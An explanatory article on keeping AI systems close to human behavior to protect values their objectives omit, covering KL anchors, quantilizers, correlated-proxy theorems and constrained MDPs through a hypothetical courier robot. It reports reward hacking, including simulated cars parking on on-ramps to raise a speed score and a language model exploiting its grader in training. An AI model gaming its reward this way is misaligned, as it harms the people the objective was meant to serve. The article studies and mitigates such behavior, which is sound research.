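# Baseline behavior as a carrier of unstated human values

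## Two ways to protect what an objective leaves out

In AI safety, a baseline is a reference pattern of behavior that designers keep a system close to while it pursues a goal. The pattern usually comes from recordings of what people did or from a model trained on their actions or writing. Designers use baselines because nobody can write a complete objective, and a system that optimizes an incomplete one can damage things people care about but never thought to mention. An unstated value is anything people care about that appears in neither the system's objective nor its constraints.

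Human behavior respects many unstated values because people hold them, so keeping a machine close to that behavior can protect values its objective leaves out. But human behavior also includes habits that nobody would want a machine to copy, and researchers disagree about how much of the protection remains when the machine optimizes hard. The main alternative is to write down limits on the state of the world, which protect only what someone thought to include.

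### A courier robot

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines as a mapping from states to actions. The mapping is usually probabilistic, so the policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

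Suppose a company puts a courier robot to work in a large apartment building, and its engineers reward it for fast delivery, with one unit for each minute saved. On every round, the robot brings a loaded cart to a landing. It can leave the cart in front of the fire exit while it visits the apartments, or spend an extra minute pushing the cart to an alcove. Further on, it can wedge a security door open for the whole round or unlock it on each trip. Wedging the door also saves a minute.

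The human couriers who did the job before kept the fire exit clear on 99 out of 100 rounds, though nobody had told them to. They also wedged the security door open on 60 out of 100, which let strangers into the building.

The engineers' speed score is a proxy reward, the written or learned score that the system actually optimizes. The true reward would count everything the designers care about, including burglaries and fires, but nobody can compute it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes language model training in the same way, with trainers optimizing a proxy because they cannot access the true reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into an explicit part and an implicit part. The implicit part, called the hidden reward, is the true reward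 minus the proxy. When it is negative, it is called a hidden loss.

Suppose a blocked exit carries a hidden loss of 20 units. Blocking it earns the robot 1 unit of proxy reward but changes the true reward by −19. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the exit every round and loses 19 units each time, while the human couriers, who blocked it once in 100 rounds, lost an average of 0.19 units per round. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by this comparison, as a case where the optimized policy earns less true reward than the baseline, which here is the couriers' behavior. The paper's example comes from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers. The cars were rewarded for average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. The trained cars parked on the highway on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic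 but kept the drivers behind them from ever getting to work.

### Why nobody mentioned the exit

An engineer who had thought of the fire exit could have added a penalty for blocking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers this remedy for a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A penalty for broken vases is easy to add, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the list of possible disruptions may be too long for anyone to finish. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may cause major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

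Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, add a reason why designers forget to state some preferences. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most preferences about what not to do are satisfied. If the fire exit is clear every morning, for example, nothing prompts an engineer to specify that it should stay clear.

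Both papers connect the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to get a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, it doesn't follow from these rules alone that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a color change during the move. The programmer has to add rules that moving doesn't change color and painting doesn't change position. M actions and N properties require close to M times N such rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000.

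Logicians have more or less solved this technical version with a formal default: a property persists unless there is evidence that an action changed it. The solution does not carry over to rewards, because this default concerns facts. The courier robot may predict accurately that its cart will block the exit, but its objective lacks a default about value, something like "leave alone what people would leave alone." Such a default might be found in what people do.

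### Holding the policy, or limiting the world

A behavior anchor is a penalty or limit on how far a system's policy may depart from the baseline. Jessica Taylor presented an early formal version of the idea in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of baseline actions. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, suggests a baseline that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The worry behind the proposal was that a system might make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

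A state constraint is a limit on a named variable that describes the world. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) give engineering examples such as a minimum distance between a self-driving car and its surroundings, an altitude band for a drone, and a cap on the torque in a robot's joints. They credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work for the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward and adds costs with a ceiling on each. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) recommend separating constraints from the reward because it can be easier to state a safety requirement directly than to tune a reward until it produces safe behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues reply that constraints only move the difficulty, since somebody still has to think of them.

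An anchor needs a number for "how far." The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new policy $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_0$ in one situation, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the available actions. At the landing there are two. The human couriers block the exit with probability 1% and use the alcove with probability 99%; let the new policy do each half the time. Blocking contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.96. The alcove contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about −0.34. The total is about 1.61 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

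The order of the two policies matters. With the baseline first, the same pair gives only 0.64 nats. The gap widens for an act that people never perform. If the couriers had blocked the exit with probability zero, a policy that blocks it half the time would have infinite divergence with the new policy first and 0.69 nats with the baseline first. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the order with the new policy first as the usual penalty for language models. This order heavily penalizes outputs that the baseline rarely produces.

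The anchored robot maximizes its proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where the engineers choose $\beta$. Lambert derives the optimal policy, which multiplies the baseline probability of each action by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the action's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a choice between two actions, this multiplies the baseline odds of the higher-reward action by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Each of the robot's shortcuts saves one minute, so $\Delta$ is 1, which gives the values in the table.

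| Policy | Exit blocked | Door wedged open |
|---|---|---|
| Human couriers | 1% | 60% |
| Speed reward alone | 100% | 100% |
| Speed reward, strong anchor ($\beta$ = 1) | 3% | 80% |
| Speed reward, weak anchor ($\beta$ = 0.2) | 60% | over 99% |
| Speed reward, limit on cart speed | 100% | 100% |
| Speed reward, limit on cart speed, door must stay shut | 100% | 0% |

The strong anchor keeps the exit almost as clear as the human couriers did, although no one ever mentioned exits to the robot. No constraint in the table protects the exit, however strictly the robot obeys it, because none of them covers it. But once the building manager has named the door, a constraint keeps it shut whatever the couriers' habits were. The anchor does worse on the door than the couriers did, because the reward favors wedging it open and the baseline barely discourages this.

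The weak anchor also fails to keep the exit clear, so an anchor on its own guarantees little. How well it protects a value depends on how consistently people respect that value and how much violating it raises the proxy reward. If the human couriers had blocked the exit only once in 10,000 rounds, even the weak anchor would have kept the blocking rate below 2%. With the same human rate, if blocking had saved ten minutes instead of one, the blocking rate would have risen to 69% even under the strong anchor.

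### Where the baseline comes from

The most direct baseline is a record of human actions. Carey used 380 recorded games of video pinball, among other data, as the baseline for systems meant to play without using a known trick for raising the score. Such a record contains what people did, including their faults, and none of a model's guesses. But the learner sees only samples of human behavior, not the full distribution, which Carey lists as a source of error that the theory doesn't account for. A log of 1,000 courier rounds would contain about ten blocked exits and possibly nothing about what couriers do when the lobby floods.

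A model fitted to the record can fill such gaps by generalizing. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied simulated cars in a situation close to the courier robot's. Their reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no term for following distance or giving way. They fitted a small model to 30 minutes of human driving, froze it, and penalized the KL divergence between that model and the policy in training, with the human model as the first argument. Cars trained without the penalty drove fast and threaded through narrow gaps. Adding it made them keep larger distances, cut in less and yield at intersections, and lengthened the average trip from 38 time steps to 64. It also reduced at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to about 0.7% of test scenes.

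The reward included collisions, so the drop in collisions is evidence of better driving more than of an unstated value. Yielding and following distance are closer to the fire exit example, but the evidence for them is weaker because the researchers judged them mostly by watching videos. They did measure pace, and the anchor cut the average gap along the direction of travel between the trained car and the human it replaced from 13.3 to 5.6 meters. All of these results come from simulation. The cars trained among copies of themselves, and the human traffic in the collision test was a recording that could not react to them.

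In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) deliberately left road rules and safe distances out of the reward, so that the policies would have to get them from the human model. The human data were imperfect. Replaying the recorded actions took the car off the road in more than 12% of cases, perhaps partly because the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions. The anchored policies went off the road in only 2% to 4% of cases. This result may not carry over to the security door, because the two proxy rewards differ. The simulator removed any car that left the road, so it lost the reward for arriving. That proxy reward therefore discouraged the fault, whereas the courier's encourages wedging the door open.

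The baseline with the widest coverage is a pretrained language model, which is trained to predict an enormous body of mostly human text. It assigns a probability to some continuation of almost any situation a person can describe. But it learned from what people write, which can differ from what they do. A courier who wedges doors open may well write that doors should stay shut. Lambert notes that the reference in language-model training is most often a model that has already gone through instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, so the baseline includes the developers' choices as well as everybody else's habits. Lambert finds the KL penalty in most implementations of training on human feedback as of 2026, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points to recent projects that left it out.

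### What a test would have to measure

A tight enough anchor passes any safety test trivially, because the policy hardly changes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a case close to this. A language model in reinforcement learning learned to exploit its grader and did so 49.8% of the time under one prompt. A KL penalty toward the initial model reduced that rate to zero, but it also kept accuracy within three points of its starting value, so most of the benefit of training was lost. A fair test of an anchor must therefore also require some improvement in the proxy reward.

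Each value also has to be tested separately, because the fire exit and the security door came from the same human record but had opposite prospects of being protected. An experimenter can pick something people care about, leave it out of the reward and the constraints, and count how often the baseline respects it. The experimenter then trains one policy with the anchor and another without it, and counts again for each. These counts would show which unstated values the baseline respects, and how often the anchored policy still respects them once optimization has raised the proxy reward by a useful amount.

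## Theorems on staying close to human behavior

Any guarantee about hidden reward requires an assumption, because a system that observes only its proxy reward has no evidence about the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a learner that observes one reward but is evaluated on another. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world where the observed rewards are the same, but a state worth x, on a scale from 0 to 1, is instead worth 1 − x. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Its regret is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for its world. If any relation between observed and true reward is possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst learner.

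One example is a household robot whose reward reading jumps to the maximum whenever it stands in the shower. A short circuit could explain this, but nothing the robot observes rules out the opposite, that the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false.

Theorems about staying close to human behavior link the proxy to the true reward through an assumption about the baseline. For quantilizers, the assumption is that people on average do little damage that the proxy fails to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume instead that the proxy correlates with the true reward in situations that are common under baseline behavior.

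### What a teacher shows without saying

Carey writes the true reward of an action $a$ as $U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy reward and $I$ is the hidden reward. Let $D$ be the baseline, the distribution of human actions. The demonstrations are k-adequate if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k$$

which means that people's average hidden loss is at most $k$. The human couriers blocked the fire exit on 1 round in 100, at a hidden loss of 20 units, so on that one choice their record is 0.2-adequate.

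Carey reasons that a teacher may leave information out of the objective, but must then demonstrate whatever behavior the objective omits. This is plausible because people can act on a value without thinking to state it. An engineer has to think of fire exits while sitting at a desk to write "keep the exit clear" into an objective, while a courier only has to notice the exit when standing in front of it, or be in the habit of using the alcove.

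The assumption fails when the demonstrators themselves neglect the value. If the company had paid its couriers for each minute saved, the couriers would have had the same reason as the robot to block the exit, and their record might have a much larger $k$.

Since $k$ is an average, it does not limit the damage from any single act. An act that people commit once in a million rounds could cause a hidden loss of 200,000 units and add only 0.2 to the average. A safe system must therefore avoid making rare acts common.

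### Choosing from the top fraction

A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their combined baseline probability reaches $q$. It then picks among them in proportion to how often people take them, so an action above the cutoff with baseline probability $D(a)$ gets probability $D(a)/q$. The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. With $q = 1$, the system copies people. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it settles on the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

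At the courier's landing, with $q = 0.1$, the top tenth of human behavior includes every round with a blocked exit (1% of all rounds), and trips to the alcove make up the other 9%. Dividing these shares by 0.1 shows that the robot blocks the exit on 10% of rounds and uses the alcove on 90%.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the baseline, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Suppose also that the hidden reward is never positive, so that the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one. Then

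$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[I] = \sum_a Q(a)\,I(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,I(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[I]}{q} \;\ge\; -\frac{k}{q}$$

The first inequality holds because $I(a)$ is zero or negative, so giving it a larger weight can only lower the sum. Adding the proxy reward gives the guarantee, which Carey credits to Taylor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose people's actions average 1.0 in proxy reward and at most 0.02 in hidden loss. Suppose also that the top tenth of those actions averages 1.5 in proxy reward and the top hundredth averages 1.7.

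| System | Average proxy reward | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation ($q$ = 1) | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.01 | 1.7 | 2 | −0.3 |

Moving from imitation to $q = 0.1$ adds up to 0.18 of hidden loss, so it improves the guarantee whenever it raises the proxy reward by more than that. Moving from imitation to $q = 0.01$ would have to raise the proxy reward by more than 1.98. The guarantee is a lower bound, and if none of the top actions does any hidden damage, the 0.01-quantilizer earns the full 1.7.

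*Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule by assuming that the proxy does not overestimate the true reward by much on average across the baseline. The system then chooses as if the true reward were as bad as that assumption permits. Taking the best-scoring action is unsafe because the proxy could greatly overrate an action that people rarely take, and this would barely raise its average error. The system may also decline to act, and it acts with certainty only if the quantilizer's guarantee is above zero. It would never act on the guarantee of −0.3 in the table.

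Carey also restates Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee under these assumptions. If all the hidden loss falls on the action whose probability another rule raises by the largest factor over the baseline, that rule does no better than a quantilizer that multiplies probabilities by the same factor. If the rule gives any probability to an action that people never take, its possible loss has no limit, because the demonstrations don't bound the harm from that action.

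This last point counts against a simple way of mixing imitation and optimization, which is to score each action on both and take the one with the highest weighted sum. When actions form a continuum, as steering angles do, every exact action has a baseline probability of zero, so a system that settles on one has no guaranteed minimum performance.

The KL divergence penalty described earlier avoids this problem because it yields a randomized policy, but it multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows with the reward. With the strong anchor, the blocking rate therefore rose from 1 in 10,000 to 69% when blocking saved ten minutes. A 0.1-quantilizer would have kept the rate at 0.1%, however many minutes blocking saved.

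### The same factor multiplies faults

The cap of $1/q$ applies to both harmful and harmless actions. If people commit an act 1% of the time, the system may commit it 10% of the time at $q = 0.1$ and every time at $q = 0.01$. At the landing, the 0.1-quantilizer reaches its worst case exactly. It earns 0.1 units of proxy reward and loses 2 units of hidden reward, for a true reward of −1.9 a round, compared with −0.19 for the human couriers.

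Only faults that raise the proxy score become more common in this way, and an act that people never commit still has zero probability. Dawdling on the stairs lowers a courier's speed score, so the quantilizer discards it. It keeps faults that save time, such as wedging the security door open. Couriers do this in 60 of every 100 rounds, which is enough to fill the entire top tenth, so the robot wedges the door every time.

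A familiar objection to systems that settle for a good result instead of the best one is that they might build a maximizer to do their work, since a maximizer would certainly produce a good result. MIRI explains that the cap lets a quantilizer avoid this if delegating to a maximizer would be bizarre under the baseline. This protection depends on human habit, and it weakens if people start handing their own decisions to powerful optimizers.

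### When copying or optimizing does better

The guarantee of $\mathbb{E}[U] - k/q$ relies on hidden reward never being positive. Carey extends it to hidden rewards of at most $c$, where the floor becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With $k = 0.02$ and $q = 0.1$, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 lowers the guarantee in the example from 1.3 to 0.4, and allowing benefits of up to 1 lowers it to −7.7. The guarantee weakens because beneficial actions in the record can offset harmful ones in the average, and the quantilizer may keep only the harmful ones.

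Suppose a courier stops to check on a frail resident on half of the rounds, which brings a hidden gain of 100 units each time. On the other half, the courier takes a shortcut through the boiler room, which brings a hidden loss of 100. The average hidden reward is zero, so the record looks perfect. But the rounds with the shortcut are faster, so a 0.5-quantilizer takes it on every round and loses 100 units each time. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses can be any size, only exact imitation limits how much can be lost.

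If hidden losses instead have a limit and hidden gains have none, full optimization guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus the largest possible hidden loss, while imitation still guarantees 0.98 in the example. If the highest proxy reward is 2.0 and no act can do more than 0.5 units of hidden damage, optimization guarantees 1.5 and beats imitation. If an act can do 5 units of damage, optimization guarantees only −3. Carey finds that a quantilizer with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 has no advantage here, since either full optimization or imitation always gives the best guarantee.

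Quantilizing therefore suits values that people express by not doing something, such as not blocking an exit. Keeping the exit clear earns no bonus and blocking it causes a loss, so the hidden reward is never above zero. Unwritten kindnesses, such as the visit to the resident, violate this assumption because their hidden reward is positive. Quantilizers may still do better on particular tasks than the theorem guarantees, since Carey's beat full optimizers even in two simulated tasks where they had no guarantee.

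Taylor raised a larger version of the same concern, which MIRI mentions in its summary. Ordinary actions might tend to have very good or very bad consequences, for instance through long chains of cause and effect. These consequences would roughly cancel out across human behavior as a whole, but a system that favors some actions over others could cause the bad ones without enough good ones to offset them.

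### Trusting the baseline, once and many times

The theorems take the baseline $D$ as given, and MIRI cautions that the results depend strongly on how designers specify it. Learning $D$ from human records introduces errors, including actions that no person would take.

Even with an accurate model of people, rare actions matter more than typical ones. One can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 100 actions from the baseline and keeping the one that scores best. If 1 draw in 10,000 is a disaster that scores well, 100 draws have about a 1% chance of including one. Designers who inspect a few dozen draws would almost certainly not see it. Carey adds that a quantilizer trained from examples only approximates the one in the theorem and may do worse than the theorem guarantees.

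Quantilizers are also limited on tasks that require rare actions. If only one in a million human attempts solves a hard problem, a system needs $q$ near one in a million to find the solution reliably. The bound on hidden loss is then a million times $k$, which makes it useless unless $k$ is tiny. The method suits tasks where a modest improvement over people is enough.

Repeated choices cause another problem. Suppose the building has two fire exits and the couriers block each one on 10% of rounds, independently, so both are blocked on 1% of rounds. Blocking one exit does little harm because residents can use the other, but blocking both could be fatal. At each exit, blocking fills the top tenth of the robot's ranked options, so a robot that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each exit blocks both on every round, 100 times as often as the couriers do.

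If the robot ranks whole rounds and picks from the top tenth, it blocks both exits on at most 10% of rounds. This safer method treats a complete plan as a single action, which becomes unwieldy as plans get longer. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and MIRI left open whether some variant could fix this.

Everitt and colleagues studied a related problem with a quantilizer that uses no human data. Their system explores until it has seen every state, picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If false rewards affect at most 0.1% of states and states with high true reward are common, the system's long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Under similar conditions, learners that optimize can have regret close to 1. The rarity of false rewards protects this system, much as the rarity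 of misconduct protects a system with a human baseline.

However, few real tasks let a system collect reward by standing still. Picking at random among high-scoring policies instead does not work, because there may be hundreds of routes to the one shower with the short circuit, in which case nearly every high-scoring policy leads there. Everitt and colleagues fix this by requiring the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. They describe the procedure as impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

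### A proxy that works where people go

Laidlaw and colleagues analyze long sequences of actions directly, without assuming anything about the sign of the hidden reward. They start from how designers choose a proxy, which is to picture ordinary behavior and pick a score that goes up when things go well. Average speed in the traffic simulator was one such score.

They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the baseline visits. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rewards rise and fall together exactly. The proxy may be wrong by any amount in states and actions that the baseline rarely or never visits.

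Stricter definitions exclude the cases that matter. Laidlaw and colleagues recall that Joar Skalse and others earlier tried to define proxies that no optimizer could exploit, but only rescaled copies of the true reward met the definition. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, but noted that all their examples violate this assumption.

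A proxy can correlate well with the true reward overall but badly on a particular value. At the landing alone, the correlation between the courier's speed score and the true reward is −1, because the only way to save a minute there is to block the exit. The speed score can still qualify as a correlated proxy if saving minutes is usually harmless over the rest of the round.

To compare policies over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state over time:

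$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that, at step $t$, the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries of the occupancy measure sum to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards of all pairs $(s,a)$, each weighted by its entry, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, whatever that reward contains.

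They measure the distance between occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's occupancy measure. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between new and old frequencies and subtracts one. KL divergence averages only the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalizes rare acts far less. The policy that blocks the exit half the time had a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the couriers' behavior, and its chi-squared divergence is about 24 if the landing is the whole environment. If the couriers had blocked the exit once in 10,000 rounds, the KL divergence would have risen only to 3.9, but the chi-squared divergence would have risen to about 2,500.

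Now let $G$ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the baseline and $T$ its gain in true reward. Measure each in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

for any policy that stays within the states and actions the baseline visits at least occasionally.

The proof splits the proxy, in standardized units, into $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the baseline, the remainder averages zero and has variance $1-r^2$. A new policy can raise this average by favoring situations where the remainder is high, which is how reward hacking happens. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to the remainder's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

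Take $r = 0.8$, which gives the remainder a standard deviation of 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 at a divergence of 1 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. For a policy with a proxy gain of 1.0 at a divergence of 4, the bound is (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25. This second policy may still do better than the baseline, but the theorem guarantees only that it will do no more than a quarter of a standard deviation worse.

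For a single choice, this bound also applies to quantilizers. A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by $1/q$, so its chi-squared divergence from the baseline is $1/q - 1$. If the proxy reward of human actions follows a bell curve and $r = 0.8$, the guarantees are as follows.

| $q$ | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
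| 0.25 | 3 | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 |

As in Taylor's theorem, selection improves the guarantee at first, but too much eliminates it. Here this happens at about $q = 0.1$, even though the proxy is good.

### Limits of the correlation bound

The bound suggests a training rule that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty's weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Choosing the weight requires a value for $r$, which depends on the true reward. Designers could estimate $r$ by asking people to judge a sample of baseline behavior, but those people might overlook the same values that the engineers did.

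Following this rule may also produce no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any $r$ between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy beats the baseline on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The rule still prevents reward hacking there, because it never prefers a policy with a negative bound to the baseline.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a related difficulty in four gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. The paper compares a safe baseline, a policy that hacked the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward, and looks for a penalty weight that would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. With one method of turning learned values into actions, such a weight existed in all ten training runs in one gridworld and in none of the runs in the other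 three. With another method, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four gridworlds.

No weight can favor the good policy over the hack if the hack scores higher on the proxy and is no further from the baseline. The test compared only three policies at a time, so some intermediate policy might still have improved on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues did improve on the baseline in their own simulators.

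Occupancy measures are also hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the new policy's visits from the baseline's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate and analyzes how many samples it needs, assuming that the network's model class contains the true log-ratio between the two occupancy measures. In a large environment, an inaccurate estimate could make a policy look closer to the baseline than it is.

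### Why limiting action probabilities is not enough

The usual KL penalty is much easier to apply and limits how far the policy's action probabilities depart from the baseline's in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this gives no comparable guarantee when a policy acts over many steps. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, and for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared, they construct an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy where some policy beats the baseline on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

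The construction has a good state and a bad state, and a policy that enters the bad state can never leave. The true reward is higher in the good state, while the proxy reward is higher in the bad one. The two rewards agree elsewhere, which keeps their overall correlation at $r$.

Suppose the baseline slips with a probability of 1% per step and a new policy slips with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats, so the penalty is tiny. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from one half to about one third. With slip rates of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the divergence is only 0.0004 nats, but the good state's share falls by almost the same amount. A penalty on the occupancy measure measures this change directly. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the danger with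 an insulin controller that gives slightly smaller doses than the baseline. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The distinction disappears for a language model that writes one response to one prompt and then receives a reward. The response is the only action, so limiting its probability also limits the occupancy measure. For KL divergence, the two are equivalent even if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The equivalence generally fails for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because the replies they get back are partly random.

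### Measured from where people already are

Both theorems measure results relative to the baseline. Taylor's bound on hidden loss is a multiple of the loss people already cause, and Theorem 5.1 guarantees a minimum gain over the baseline's true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the new policy falls short of the best possible one by at most the baseline's own shortfall minus the guaranteed gain. A guaranteed gain of 0.375 standard deviations leaves a shortfall of at most 0.125 if the baseline falls 0.5 short of the best policy, and at most 4.625 if it falls 5 short.

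A robot that copied the couriers exactly would satisfy both theorems while leaving the security door open on 60 rounds in 100. The guarantees cover total true reward, not each value within it, so a robot that earned more overall could still wedge the door open more often than the couriers did, as long as its gains elsewhere were larger than the harm.

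## Theorems on constraining named variables

A state constraint does not use the human couriers' record, so it can keep the security door shut even though they wedged it open. Its weakness is that someone has to write it, and several theorems describe what happens to whatever the writer leaves out.

### A limit that anyone can check

A constrained Markov decision process puts a limit $d_i$ on each of $m$ costs $C_i$. Achiam and colleagues define the task as

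$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted, and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of the $i$-th cost, discounted in the same way. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limit as a budget.

Suppose the building manager counts 1 unit against the robot for every round on which it wedges the security door open, and allows an average of 0.05 units per round. Wedging the door saves a minute, so the robot uses its full allowance and wedges the door open on 5 rounds in 100.

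The manager can check such a limit by counting open doors. An anchor's weight is harder to interpret, since nobody could have guessed from $\beta$ = 1 alone that the robot would wedge the door open on 80% of rounds. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raises the same problem for safety penalties inside a reward, where a designer cannot check before training which penalty weight matches the safety they want. The system learns unsafe behavior if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Achiam also expects constraints to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

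The standard limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still behave badly whenever a rare event occurs. Suppose the elevator fails on 1 round in 20, and the robot wedges the door open on exactly those rounds. The average is 0.05, which is within the limit, but the door is open every time the elevator fails. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this by limiting the expected future cost after every history that the policy can reach. Once the elevator fails, the robot would have to keep its expected cost for the rest of the round under a limit set for that situation.

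None of this helps when a cost is missing from the list, which is the difficulty Laidlaw and colleagues raised. Achiam partly answers this by arguing that people don't have to write every constraint by hand, because methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

### What happens to the attributes nobody mentions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with $L$ attributes that people care about, such as speed and quiet. People always prefer more of each attribute, and attribute $i$ cannot fall below $b_i$. The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ measures resource use and rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot's proxy reward depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot raises this proxy as far as the possible states allow.

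Their Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state under this optimization, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. For the proof, suppose an unmentioned attribute ended above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy reward, so the robot had not finished optimizing.

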